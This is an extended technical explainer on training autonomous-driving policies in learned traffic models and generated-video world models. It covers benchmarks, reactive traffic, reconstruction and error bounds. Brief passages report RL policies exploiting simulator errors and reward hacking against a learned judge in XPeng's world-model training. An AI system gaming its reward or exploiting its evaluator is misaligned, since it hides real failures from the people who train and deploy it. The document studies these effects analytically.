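Other researchers replace the formula with models learned from large collections of recorded driving. Many of these models resemble language models. SMART, a widely used example, divides movement into a vocabulary of half-second pieces. For every vehicle, a neural network assigns a probability to each possible next piece, given the map and what all the vehicles have done so far. The program draws one piece per vehicle, moves everything forward half a second, and repeats. Like Dreamer's discrete codes, the vocabulary lets the model treat braking and holding speed as separate options instead of averaging them. Diffusion models, a second family, start with random paths and refine them step by step into plausible ones.

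The main test for such models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. As *TerraZero* describes it, the model receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the remaining 8 seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. The score measures how likely the recorded behaviour is among the simulated versions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes nine component measures in three groups, covering how vehicles move, interact and keep to the road. Collisions count for more in the score than distances to other objects.

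*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) reports scores for 1,000 random scenes, calculated with the 2024 version of the test. The recordings themselves scored 0.80, so a perfect score of 1 isn't realistic. Random movement scored 0.41, IDM 0.67 and SMART 0.74, so SMART closed about half of the gap between IDM and the recordings.

The leading models score almost the same on the 2025 version. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for a model trained purely by imitation, compared with 0.7857 for *RLFTSim* (2026), which fine-tunes a traffic model by reinforcement learning with the realism score as the reward. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists another fine-tuned model, SMART-R1, at 0.7855. Its own model scores lower, at 0.7145, mainly because of collisions and vehicles leaving the road, but it lets the user adjust how the simulated drivers behave.

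Self-play traffic still scores slightly lower on this measure. Chang and colleagues' traffic scores 0.721 on the 2024 version, compared with 0.752 for a fine-tuned SMART. Its lower score mentioned earlier came from the 2023 version, and scores from different years can't be compared directly.

### Whether realistic traffic is good training traffic

The Waymo challenge lets the traffic model drive every vehicle, including the ego vehicle. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives the ego vehicle and the model has to respond to it. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, tested the effect of this difference by making the ego vehicle follow its recorded path while the model drove the other vehicles. In one scene, the ego vehicle stopped as the light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind ran into it. When the model controlled both cars, the ego vehicle drove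 through the junction and the two did not collide. A policy trained in such traffic would learn that stopping at junctions is dangerous.

Schofield and colleagues found that, after this change, realism fell by more than 0.05 in 17 per cent of scenes for a model called TrafficBots V1.5, 36 per cent for GUMP and 0.6 per cent for SMART. GUMP had a higher realism score than TrafficBots (0.702 against 0.662), but its realism fell this much in more than twice as many scenes. They attribute the problem to training in which the model controls all the vehicles, whereas SMART learns from recordings. To reduce it, they made a random 10 per cent of road users follow their recorded movements during training. This cut TrafficBots' rate from 17 to 7 per cent but slightly lowered its realism score, to 0.655, so choosing between the two versions by realism alone would select the worse training environment.

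But in this test the ego vehicle still did what a human driver had done, which a policy in training often won't do. For *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording, for example by turning the other way, changing lanes or stopping. They selected ego paths that would force others to react but leave them a reasonable way to avoid a collision. The table gives the average number of vehicles per scene that hit the ego vehicle and were at fault.

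| Traffic | Average distance from recorded paths (m) | Collisions when the model drives the ego vehicle | Collisions when the ego vehicle departs from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | – | 0.98 |
| CTG (diffusion) | 1.94 | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 1.16 | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| MTR (path prediction) | 2.55 | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| SMART | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok (similar to SMART) | 0.83 | 0.010 | 0.141 |

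All the learned models did better than replay, most of them much better. But SMART's vehicles caused about 11 times as many collisions when the ego vehicle departed from the recording as when SMART drove it. Schofield and colleagues' test had hardly affected SMART, probably because the ego vehicle in that test was recorded and so behaved like the vehicles in SMART's training data. The scenes in ReactSim-Bench are deliberately difficult, so its collision rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

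Realism only partly predicted these results. SMART and TrajTok matched the recordings most closely and also reacted best, but MTR matched them less closely than CTG and caused less than a quarter as many collisions. The Waymo challenge can even reward the wrong update rate. According to Zhang and colleagues, models tend to score better there when they update their plans less often, because fewer errors accumulate. In ReactSim-Bench, updating more than once a second generally helped, because the simulated drivers responded sooner to the ego vehicle.

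A high realism score doesn't guarantee careful driving either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared SMART with the method mentioned earlier that adds 30 minutes of human driving to self-play. When one policy drove all the vehicles, SMART had a collision rate of 6.1 per cent, even after training on the full Waymo dataset, against 0.2 per cent for the self-play policies. An ego policy trained among SMART's drivers would encounter far more crashes than it would among human drivers, and might become too cautious.

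### Effects on the policy

The choice of traffic model changes how good a policy appears. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hagedorn and colleagues, who replaced IDM with learned traffic in tests of many planners. Scores fell, so IDM had made the planners look better than they were. They fell by different amounts, and the ranking changed. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, however, because several measures compare the planner with the recorded human driver, whose path becomes harder to follow once the traffic reacts.

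Distelzweig and colleagues trained PPO policies by self-play and tested them among different kinds of drivers. A policy with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM drivers and did not steadily fall over 100 billion training steps. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policies overfit to the traffic they trained in. The policies' overall scores are weaker evidence of overfitting, because a rule-based planner with no training showed a similar relative drop. In difficult scenes, PPO scored 59 among PPO drivers and 45 among IDM drivers, while the rule-based planner scored 21 and 15. PPO traffic therefore seems to be easier for planners in general, whether or not they were trained in it.

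Direct comparisons of training traffic are rarer. *SimScale* (2025) trained camera-based planners to copy an expert's path in simulated scenes in which other traffic either reacted or did not. Reactive traffic raised the score from 43.7 to 44.4 with one image network and from 45.6 to 46.7 with another, even though there were fewer reactive scenes (120,000 versus 141,000). The gains are small, but imitation may benefit less from reactive traffic than reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from the consequences of its own actions.

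Chang and colleagues found a larger effect with reinforcement learning. They trained one driving policy alongside pedestrians and cyclists that were also learning, and another with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On 80 difficult test scenes, the first scored 67.5 and the second 54.2. On a broader set of 335 scenes, the difference was smaller, 70.1 against 66.7. Better models of other road users may explain the improvement, but some of it could come simply from the first policy having trained with cyclists.

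## Training driving policies in generated video

Traffic models supply the positions of other road users, but a policy that drives from cameras also needs images of them. Gigapixel's simple drawings look little like a real street. Researchers make more realistic images from driving recordings, either by reconstructing the recorded street in three dimensions or by training a model to generate new video. Unlike Dreamer's compressed code, these images can serve as input to any camera-based policy, including one that a carmaker already uses.

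### Reconstructing a recorded street

The usual technique is **3D Gaussian splatting**. A program represents the street as a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs. It adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and transparency until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the recorded frames. It can then render the street from positions the camera never occupied, so a policy can steer differently from the human driver and receive the resulting images. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based policy by reinforcement learning in such photorealistic replicas.

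A reconstruction predicts only what the cameras would see, so the vehicles' motion has to come from another source. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vehicle model for the ego vehicle and mostly replays the recorded paths of other road users, with all the drawbacks of log replay.

The reconstructed images are good near the recorded path. Lin and colleagues gave three driving policies real and reconstructed frames of the same drives, and the policies' errors in predicting the car's motion were nearly the same on both. Farther from the path, the recording contains less information about what the car would see. If the recorded car followed a van, for example, no frame shows the road just ahead of the van, so the program can't determine the colour or position of the blobs there. A policy that pulls out to overtake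 would see smears or holes. Lin and colleagues therefore discard any rollout that strays too far from the recording. This keeps the images reliable but removes the large deviations from which a policy might learn most.

### Correcting an existing policy

Lin and colleagues start with a policy trained to imitate human drivers. Their program rotates and warps the policy's planned paths, adds noise, drives the altered paths in the reconstruction, and scores the results with a formula. Two neural networks then learn from these rollouts. An adapter learns the correction that would turn the original plan into the best-scoring alternative, and a value model learns to estimate a plan's return, which depends on route following, lane position, collisions and speed. When the car drives, the adapter produces several corrected plans and the program carries out the one with the highest estimated return.

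They tested this with three existing policies in HUGSIM, on 70 scenes from the training set:

| Original policy | Driving score, before → after | Route completion, before → after | Collision avoidance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4 → 66.4 | 39.4 → 93.6 | 56.9 → 76.4 |
| VAD | 31.9 → 67.0 | 50.1 → 94.9 | 68.4 → 75.4 |
| LTF | 46.7 → 60.0 | 65.2 → 93.1 | 71.3 → 70.8 |

Most of the improvement is in route completion. LTF, the best of the original policies, got much farther along its routes but was no better at avoiding collisions. Two other camera-based policies that Lin and colleagues trained on the same altered drives scored 33.6 and 45.1, so the extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gains. The researchers also report improvements in unfamiliar scenes and in scenes with an added aggressive vehicle. But HUGSIM produced both the training data and the tests, so the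 corrected policies may have adapted partly to its rendering and replayed traffic.

### Generating the next frames

NVIDIA argues that the captured data limit what reconstructions can show, and has built a generative model, OmniDreams, as an alternative. Such a model receives the latest frames and a description of what should happen next, which always includes the ego vehicle's movement and often a map and the positions of other vehicles. It starts with random noise and removes it in several steps to produce plausible next frames. Because the model has learned from many streets, it can fill in the road ahead of the van even though no camera recorded it.

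However, the model guesses what it fills in, so it may add a parked car that was never there or leave out one that was. Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) found in *BirdDreams* that a version of OmniDreams without information about other vehicles' movements sometimes made cars disappear or manoeuvre implausibly at complex junctions.

Long rollouts are also difficult because the model is normally trained to predict the next frames from recorded ones, but in a rollout it has to continue from its own output. Small flaws in one set of frames lead to larger flaws in the next, a visual form of compounding error. *HorizonDrive* (2026) reduces this drift by having the model generate a long rollout, then training it to predict the true recorded frames from that flawed history. A version that needs only four noise-removal steps to generate 10 frames at a time then learns to match the corrected model.

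On clips of about 20 seconds, *HorizonDrive* cut a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images by 52 per cent, and a similar measure for video by 37 per cent, compared with the best earlier methods for long rollouts. For minute-long rollouts, it provides only example videos. These results all concern video quality, and the paper doesn't train a driving policy. The correction also depends on recordings, so when a policy does something the human driver didn't, there are no real frames to steer the model back towards.

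### Combining the two

The Chinese carmaker XPeng combines reconstruction and generation in *X-World 1.6* (GWM Team, XPeng, 2026). One version of its model receives a rendering of the reconstructed street with all moving objects removed. The model follows this rendering for buildings, kerbs and road layout, adds traffic, traffic lights and road markings according to separate instructions, and produces matching video for seven cameras.

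To keep the generator from simply copying the rendering, XPeng trained it on about a million pairs in which the rendering and the real video follow different paths through the street. The generator has to take the scenery from the rendering and the movement from the video. The rendering provides a fixed record of places the camera has seen, but the generator still fills gaps in that record by guesswork. XPeng also acknowledges that its rollouts can exceed 30 seconds but that the model does not retain everything in them. If a lorry hides part of the street for a long time, that part may look different when it reappears.

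comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance software openpilot, has trained policies in both kinds of environment. One of its simulators shifts recorded images to the viewpoint the car would have had after a different action, which is a simpler relative of reconstruction. The other generates images with a learned world model. Its policies learn from human driving data and need no hand-coded driving rules. The company tested policies from both simulators in closed-loop simulation and in a driver-assistance system on real roads.

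Shifted images become more distorted the farther the simulated car is from the recorded path. A policy could learn to use this distortion to estimate its distance from the path and steer back without looking at the lane markings. It would do well in the simulator but lack this cue on the road, where real cameras don't produce the distortion. This is model exploitation through errors in the images, and it can happen even if the model predicts every vehicle's movement correctly.

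*Lao Siji* (2026) describes an attempt to improve openpilot further by training it in reconstructed scenes. Its training program leaves the image network unchanged and retrains the layers after it on situations that the policy itself reached in simulation.

### One pass through the training loop

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) gives an unusually complete description of reinforcement learning in generated video. Training starts from an existing camera-based policy and repeats these steps:

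1. The policy receives camera images, the car's recent path and its present motion, and proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds.
2. A conventional controller works out how to follow that trajectory, and simple equations of motion give the car's next position and heading.
3. The world model receives the new position, a map and the positions of obstacles, and generates the next images.
4. A program calculates the reward.
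5. After enough steps, PPO updates the policy and its value function.

The world model does not learn during this process. It is also frozen in RoXDrive, a 2026 research system that XPeng cites as a public example of the same approach. RoXDrive's reward covers safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the centre of the lane. If the same reward also adjusted the world model, training could raise the predicted reward by making the predicted road easier instead of improving the driving.

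XPeng encountered a related problem when it used reinforcement learning to improve the world model itself. One reward was another neural network's score for how well the generated video matched the requested movement of the car. Used alone, this reward led to what *X-World 1.6* calls reward hacking, in which the score rises without a real improvement. A learned judge can therefore be exploited in the same way as a learned environment. Adding a second score for visual quality made training stable.

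### Where the reward comes from

Xiaomi avoids a learned judge for driving. Its program calculates the reward from the car's position, the lane markings and the listed obstacles, without looking at the generated images. The calculation has six terms, including a penalty of 1 for a collision and a bonus for progress equal to the distance covered in the step, up to 5 metres, divided by 5. The term for close approaches depends on the shortest time to collision t, in seconds:

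r = −max( 0, min( 1, (3 − t) / 1.5 ) )

The penalty is zero at 3 seconds or more, 0.5 at 2.25 seconds, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 1.5 seconds. The matching penalty in Zhu and colleagues' car-following reward starts much earlier and has no maximum. The designers also have to weight the reward terms, because with equal weights, 5 metres of progress would cancel the penalty for a collision.

Calculating the reward from positions has a clear advantage over learning to predict it from images, which cut *Raw2Drive*'s score almost in half. But the images and the reward then come from different sources, which may not match. If the list of obstacles contains a cyclist who has disappeared from the generated video, the policy is penalized for hitting something that wasn't in its images, and it may become too cautious on empty roads. If the video shows a cyclist who isn't on the list, the policy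 receives no penalty for driving straight through, and thousands of such cases would teach it to ignore cyclists.

The reward can also penalize the policy for unrealistic behavior by other vehicles. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* illustrates the benefit of its training with a scene in which a stopped vehicle blocks the lane. The newly trained policy drives around the vehicle, while an older policy waits behind it and a car approaching from the rear hits the waiting car. A human driver in the rear car would probably have braked. If that car was only following its recorded path, the collision is an error in the simulation, and a policy trained on many such scenes would learn to treat waiting as dangerous.

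When a policy trained in generated video makes a bad choice, the cause can be hard to find. *BranchDrive* (2026) lists three possibilities: the predicted future was wrong, the estimated reward was wrong, or the program compared the possible actions incorrectly. To separate them, it carries out several different actions from the same starting point in the CARLA simulator and records what happens. Researchers can then check a world model's predictions against known outcomes, although these outcomes are simulated and don't come from real streets.

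### What Xiaomi and XPeng measured

Xiaomi tested its policy on 1,000 scenes not used for training. The policy collided in 0.4 per cent of them, compared with 1.2 and 1.4 per cent for two policies without this training. It completed 96.3 per cent of the scenes, compared with 95.2 per cent for the better of the two, and made about the same progress.

That is 4 collisions instead of 12 or 14. If the scenes are independent, the difference of 8 between 4 and 12 has a standard error of √16, or 4, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The test also took place inside the kind of simulator in which the policy had trained, so a policy that had learned to exploit the world model would also do well.

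In a second experiment, Xiaomi ran six versions of its driving policy in the simulator and in real vehicles. It reports that the versions ranked in the same order in both settings for hazardous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a higher number means more failures on one scale and better driving on the other. This comparison is more informative than another simulated score. But with six data points, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.99, and Xiaomi presents the two behaviours only as examples.

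XPeng's measurements concern the simulator more than the policies trained in it. Its researchers gave a driving policy real and generated video of the same event and compared where the policy planned to be at the end of its trajectory. The average distance between the two endpoints was 20.9 per cent smaller with version 1.6 of the simulator than with version 1.0. Reviewers also checked how faithfully each version reproduced known driving failures. Version 1.6 was better in 19 per cent of cases, similar in 77.4 per cent and worse in 3.6 per cent. Both results are relative to the earlier version, so they show that the simulator improved but not how large its remaining error is.

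XPeng gives only a general answer to the most important question, whether training in its simulator makes its cars drive better. *X-World 1.6* says that the complete training process has been run and that the company's own road testers noticed qualitative improvements in driving, but it gives no road-test figures. The first technical report, *X-World* (2026), says the company wants such a simulator because road testing is expensive, covers few situations and is hard to repeat. In an April press release, XPENG (2026) announced that the model was already part of its production work, including online reinforcement learning. That is good evidence that the company finds the model useful, but weak evidence that it makes the cars drive better.

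### Traffic that reacts in the video

Xiaomi's world model and the original OmniDreams both require the positions of other vehicles as input. Using positions from a recording has the same limits as log replay, and using a separate traffic model has the same limits as SMART and similar models. The remaining option is for the video model to predict the other drivers' reactions itself.

Seo and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, explain that vehicles' movements are hard to learn from camera video because vehicles hide one another and a movement of ten pixels could be a nearby car creeping forward or a distant one at speed. Their model therefore generates two videos at once, one showing the view from the car and the other a simple map seen from above, with vehicles as coloured blocks. On the map, ten pixels are always the same distance and two crossing cars don't overlap.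 At every stage of generation, the model can use information from each video to generate the other. The map helps to keep the cars' movements plausible, while the camera view contains things the map omits, such as the colour of a traffic light.

The map also improves control of the ego vehicle. If the car moves 2 metres forward, the program shifts the last map back by 2 metres and gives the shifted map to the model as a hint of how the surroundings should appear to move. On two datasets, the average distance between the requested path and the path in the generated video fell from 5.9 to 3.8 metres and from 5.4 to 3.4 metres. Seo and colleagues had to estimate the paths from the videos, so some of the remaining error may come from that estimate. Even so, training a policy requires video that shows the effects of steering corrections much smaller than these errors.

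In a test of the traffic, the ego vehicle departed from the recording, and 25 people compared videos from *BirdDreams* and a version of OmniDreams. Both models received the road layout but no information about how other vehicles would move. In 375 comparisons, participants judged the traffic more realistic in *BirdDreams* 57 per cent of the time and in OmniDreams 24 per cent; the rest were ties. They noted impossible movements, such as vehicles vanishing or passing through one another, in 9 per cent of comparisons for *BirdDreams* and 27 per cent for OmniDreams. The difference was smaller for missing reactions, which they noted in 11 per cent of comparisons for *BirdDreams* and 19 per cent for OmniDreams.

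These figures probably understate the faults, because participants listed faults only in the video they liked less. People also notice a vanished car more easily than a car that brakes half a second too late, but the late braking might do more harm to a policy. Nobody has yet reported training a policy by reinforcement learning in *BirdDreams*. Doing so is attractive partly because the generated map could supply the positions for the reward, which would then be more likely to agree with the images. But the map extends only about 35 metres in each direction, less than the 50 metres a car may need to stop from 20 m/s.

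### What generated video saves

Training in generated video makes collecting samples slow again. On four accelerator chips, *X-World 1.6* produces about 1.3 sets of seven camera images a second, shared among 12 simulated drives, so each drive gets a new set every 9 seconds on average. At that rate, one PPO batch of 2,048 steps takes 27 minutes and a million steps take nine days. Gigapixel, by comparison, produces 50,000 steps a second. XPeng's figures are for a mode in which the policy can change course at every frame. Generating eight frames at a time would be faster, but not thousands of times faster.

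This is one reason these systems improve an existing policy instead of training one from random weights. It also makes sample efficiency important again, though it mattered little in GIGAFLOW. *Lao Siji* notes that reinforcement learning from camera images requires a large number of rollouts. *RoaD* (2025) guides the policy's rollouts towards good driving, then trains the policy to imitate them, and reports needing orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning.

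Seo and colleagues trained on about 670 hours of recordings of real driving, or 24 million steps at ten per second. That is more than twice the 10 million steps that *PlanRL* allows its model-free agents in CARLA, and it doesn't include the general video on which the underlying model had already trained. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but there is no sign that a video world model reduces the total amount of driving data needed.

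Training a policy in generated video reduces trial and error on the road. The video model learns from recordings of people driving normally, so a half-trained policy never has to control a car. The same recordings can be used to train many policies with many reward functions. For a company whose cars already collect video, the additional driving may cost very little. Under the definition of sample efficiency used here, the method looks highly efficient if only the policy's own driving counts, but inefficient if the recordings count too.

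Normal driving contains few crashes, and a world model trained only on competent driving may predict a safe outcome whatever the policy does. *World Engine* (2026) reconstructs rare, dangerous situations and creates variations on them for further training. Xiaomi adds artificial data to the world model's training set. Some of it comes from CARLA, a hand-written simulator, in which the ego vehicle is disturbed or a badly driven car is placed beside it. More comes from another video generator, which adds hazards to scenes based on 10,000 real clips, and people remove the implausible results. This gives the world model examples of collisions, but much of what it learns about them comes from the simulator and the other model's output, which may be wrong in the situations where an error would be most dangerous.

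## How model error becomes driving error

The harm from a learned model's errors depends on where they occur and how the policy responds to them, so a model that is right at nearly every step can produce a dangerous policy while one that is slightly wrong at every step produces a good one. Small errors can add up over a rollout, and the policy can reach states that are missing from the data. Training also steers the policy towards actions whose value the model overestimates. The model itself is trained for average accuracy, although a car's safety depends on a few rare moments.

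### Small errors that add up

In a rollout, the program feeds each predicted state back into the model, so every prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Suppose a model overestimates the acceleration of the car ahead by 0.1 m/s². At ten steps a second, each step adds only 0.01 m/s to the error in speed, which barely affects the training loss. But the predicted gap is too long by 5 centimetres after one second, 1.25 metres after five and 5 metres after ten.

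Random errors of the same size do less harm because they partly cancel out. After five seconds, the predicted gap would typically be wrong by about 20 centimetres. The one-step loss is the same in both cases, so it can't show which kind of error a model makes.

Predictions also get worse as the predicted states move away from the training data. Janner and colleagues took a 450-step sequence of actions that made a simulated robot hop, and ran it 1,000 times in a learned model. The predictions spread out until the regular hopping motion was hard to recognise.

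A policy's own errors compound in a similar way. Lin and colleagues measured how far UniAD, one of the policies they later corrected, strayed from the recorded human path. It strayed much further when it drove in the reconstructed street than when it only received recorded frames, and the difference grew with the length of the prediction. An early deviation puts the car in a situation unlike the policy's training data, where its next plan is worse. In a learned model, the deviation also takes the rollout to states where the model is less accurate.

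Short rollouts limit compounding model error, but they cut off later consequences. MBPO can use them because SAC's critic estimates the return after the last predicted step. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, trained highway-driving policies without a critic, by following gradients through a learned model. In their tests, longer rollouts greatly improved the policies.

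### States missing from the data

Suppose the recordings show cars taking a bend with a radius of 50 metres at up to 15 m/s. At these speeds a car goes roughly where its front wheels point, which a neural network can learn. At 25 m/s, staying in the bend requires a sideways acceleration of 12.5 m/s² (speed squared divided by radius), which is more than ordinary tyres can supply even on a dry road. The network has no examples of sliding, so it may predict that the car will follow the bend.

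Crashes are the most important gap in driving data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so recordings of dangerous moments nearly always end safely. The researchers tested two existing video world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam videos of real crashes. Each model received a frame from half a second before the impact and the path the camera car actually took. Vista predicted a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12.

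In most of the other scenes, the predicted ego vehicle left the requested path, for example by stopping, or the gap between the two vehicles stopped closing because they moved together or the video froze. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. Errors like these would be serious in reinforcement learning. If a policy drove at full speed towards a crossing van, it would receive video in which its car stopped or the van disappeared, and a reward calculated from that video would include no collision penalty.

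The researchers then trained their own model on a mixture of ordinary driving and real accident videos, and it predicted 86 of the 100 crashes. Some of its lead may come from having trained on similar footage, since its training data included 6,194 crash clips from the same collection as the test. But it predicted a collision in only 8 per cent of uneventful clips from that collection, so it did not simply associate the footage with accidents.

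Another experiment tested whether the errors change decisions. A person drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, and each model compared two paths, driving on and braking. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model's predictions favoured braking in all 30 test frames, while Vista's did so in 30 per cent. Before the dummy moved, the new model favoured unnecessary braking in 3 of 30 frames and Vista in none. The frames come from only six trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference after the dummy started to cross is large.

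### A bound on the harm

Janner and colleagues derived a limit on how much harm model error and a change of policy can do together. In their analysis, an earlier policy drives in the target environment up to some moment, and the current policy then drives for k steps in the model. The return estimated in this way may be too high, but the true return is at least:

estimated return − 2 r_max · [ γᵏ⁺¹eₚ/(1 − γ)² + γᵏeₚ/(1 − γ) + k·eₘ/(1 − γ) ]

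- r_max is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor and k is the rollout length.
- eₚ is the **policy shift**, the largest difference between the current and the earlier policy in any state.
- eₘ is the model error, the average difference between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones, taken at the worst time step, when the current policy is driving.

Both differences are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the earlier policy brakes in 30 per cent of cases and the current one in 31 per cent, and both otherwise hold speed, the distance is 0.01.

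The first two terms in the brackets add up to γᵏeₚ/(1 − γ)². This part shrinks with longer rollouts, because more of the driving comes from the current policy. The last term grows, because more of the states come from the model. One extra step lowers the first part by γᵏeₚ/(1 − γ) and raises the last term by eₘ/(1 − γ), so it improves the bound only if:

eₘ < γᵏeₚ

Another predicted step is worth taking only while the model's error is smaller than the discounted policy shift. Since γᵏ falls as k rises, each further step requires a more accurate model.

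With γ = 0.99, k = 5 and both errors equal to 0.01, the policy-shift part is 95.1 and the model-error part is 5. The penalty is twice their sum, about 200 times r_max, while the largest possible return, r_max/(1 − γ), is 100 times r_max. The bound therefore doesn't rule out any return in the target environment, even for a policy with a perfect score in the model. The penalty would also be 200 times r_max with no model steps, and no rollout length makes it smaller when the two errors are equal. Halving the model error to 0.005 moves the best rollout length to 69 steps, but the penalty is still about 169 times r_max.

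The model error in the formula is also hard to know, because it is the error on the current policy's driving, while the training data come from earlier policies. Janner and colleagues derived another version that uses the error on the old data and adds an allowance for the policy shift. Taken literally, that version is best at k = 0, where the model isn't used. To justify using a model, they measured how quickly its error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

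Another weakness is that total variation does not measure the size of a mistake. A model that predicts a gap of exactly 30.00 metres when the true gap will be 30.01 has the maximum error of 1, although the difference is harmless. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) derives a bound of the same type for rollouts that stop before they leave the region where the model is reliable. Such bounds help designers choose rollout lengths, but with errors of 1 per cent the one above gives no useful guarantee about a car's driving.

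### Actions that the model overrates

An error in the model harms the driving only if the policy acts on it. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested a world model on a simulated roundabout, where it missed 7 per cent of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 0.6 per cent of safe ones. The car still had no collisions in 150 drives, presumably because its decision-making system rarely proposed the actions whose danger the model missed. Reinforcement learning in the same model would try many more actions and reinforce those with the highest predicted return. A dangerous action that the model rates as safe often has a high predicted return because it saves time.

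A planner that picks the option with the highest predicted return can overestimate that return even if the model has no bias. Suppose it compares 100 equally good ways of passing a cyclist, and each predicted return has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest prediction will be 2.5 too high. The overestimate grows as the planner searches more options, from 0.56 with two to 3.2 with 1,000.

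Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this effect, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Even if the model is unbiased for every action, the planner on average overestimates the action it chooses, by at least as much as it loses by missing the best one. They also show what the loss depends on. If e(a) is the predicted return of action a minus its true return, then:

true return of the best action − true return of the chosen action ≤ e(chosen) − e(best)

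The planner chooses the action with the highest predicted return, so the prediction for the action that is actually best can't be higher. The chosen action can therefore be worse than the best one only if the model overrates the chosen action or underrates the best one. A model could be accurate for 99 of 100 ways of passing a cyclist and still cause a crash if it badly overrates the remaining one.

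The best-known early demonstration of model exploitation comes from outside driving. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. The policy found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed. These tricks didn't work in the real game, so the policy did badly there despite doing well in the model.

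Henaff and colleagues measured the same problem in driving. They fitted a model to 45 minutes of recordings (about 2 million steps) from cameras above a Californian highway, then trained policies in the model to stay in lane and keep away from other cars. They trained one policy only to minimise the predicted driving cost, and another to also avoid states where the model's predictions were uncertain. They tested the policies among replayed traffic.

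| Policy | Predicted cost | Model's uncertainty | Average distance (m) | Reached the end safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises predicted cost only | 0.05 | 1,081 | 14.9 | 0% |
| Also avoids uncertain states | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 | 73.5% |
| Constant speed and direction | – | – | 87.3 | 16.2% |

The policy with the lowest predicted cost never reached the end of the road, and it did worse than a car that neither steered nor changed speed. The model's predictions for this policy were highly uncertain, which shows that the policy had steered the rollouts into states unlike the recordings, where the model wrongly predicted a low cost. Replayed traffic makes the test harder, but all the policies faced the same traffic. This model's images blurred far into the future, but blurring was not the whole cause, because a policy trained without the uncertainty term in a model with sharp predictions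 also had a success rate of zero.

Policies don't always exploit errors in the model. For the hopping robot, Janner and colleagues found that a trained policy's returns in the model correlated closely with its returns in the target environment. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the true return. But they used short rollouts and kept adding new data, whereas Henaff and colleagues worked with a fixed set of recordings.

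The 2026 tests of Vista and GEM used newer and much larger models, but they measured only errors that a policy could exploit, not whether a policy did exploit them. The tests used the video models only to choose between two given paths. A policy trained in Vista would have many more opportunities to find dangerous actions that the model fails to predict as dangerous.

### Accurate on average, wrong when it matters

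A model's training loss gives every step the same weight. Suppose model A predicts the leader's speed with a typical error of 0.10 m/s in all situations. Model B has a typical error of 0.09 m/s in ordinary traffic but never predicts emergency braking. If a leader brakes at 8 m/s², model B's prediction is wrong by 0.8 m/s after a tenth of a second. If one step in 10,000 involves emergency braking, the average squared errors are:

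model A: 0.10² = 0.0100

model B: 0.9999 · 0.09² + 0.0001 · 0.8² = 0.0082

Training would select model B because its loss is lower, even though a policy trained in it would never learn to allow for an emergency stop. Model A would have the lower loss only if emergency braking occurred in more than about one step in 330.

In video the imbalance is also spatial. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high covers 0.6 per cent of a 512 by 320 pixel image, the size used in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*. The researchers found that background and overall appearance dominate the usual loss, so a model trained with it produces high-quality video of ordinary driving but simulates other road users' behaviour poorly. They therefore gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain road users. This made generated vehicles, and especially pedestrians, follow prescribed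 movements more closely.

Standard measures of video quality have the same weakness as the loss. In routine driving, the new model scored as well as or better than Vista and GEM, but the difference was far smaller than the gap between predicting 86 crashes and predicting 9 or 12. Video quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a training environment contains believable crashes.

### Merging into a gap that someone else opened

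Averages can also mislead about cause and effect. Suppose researchers record 1,000 encounters in which a driver wants to change lanes but the gap is too short. In 300 of them, the driver behind the gap slows down early, and the driver who wants to merge nearly always does so. In the other 700, the driver behind keeps going, and the driver who wants to merge almost always waits. Suppose also that half of the 700 drivers who keep going would brake in time if a car forced its way in.

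| Driver behind the gap | Encounters | Recorded merges | Conflicts in recorded merges | Conflicts if the car always merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eases off early | 300 | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps going | 700 | 10 | 5 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 5 (1.8%) | 350 (35%) |

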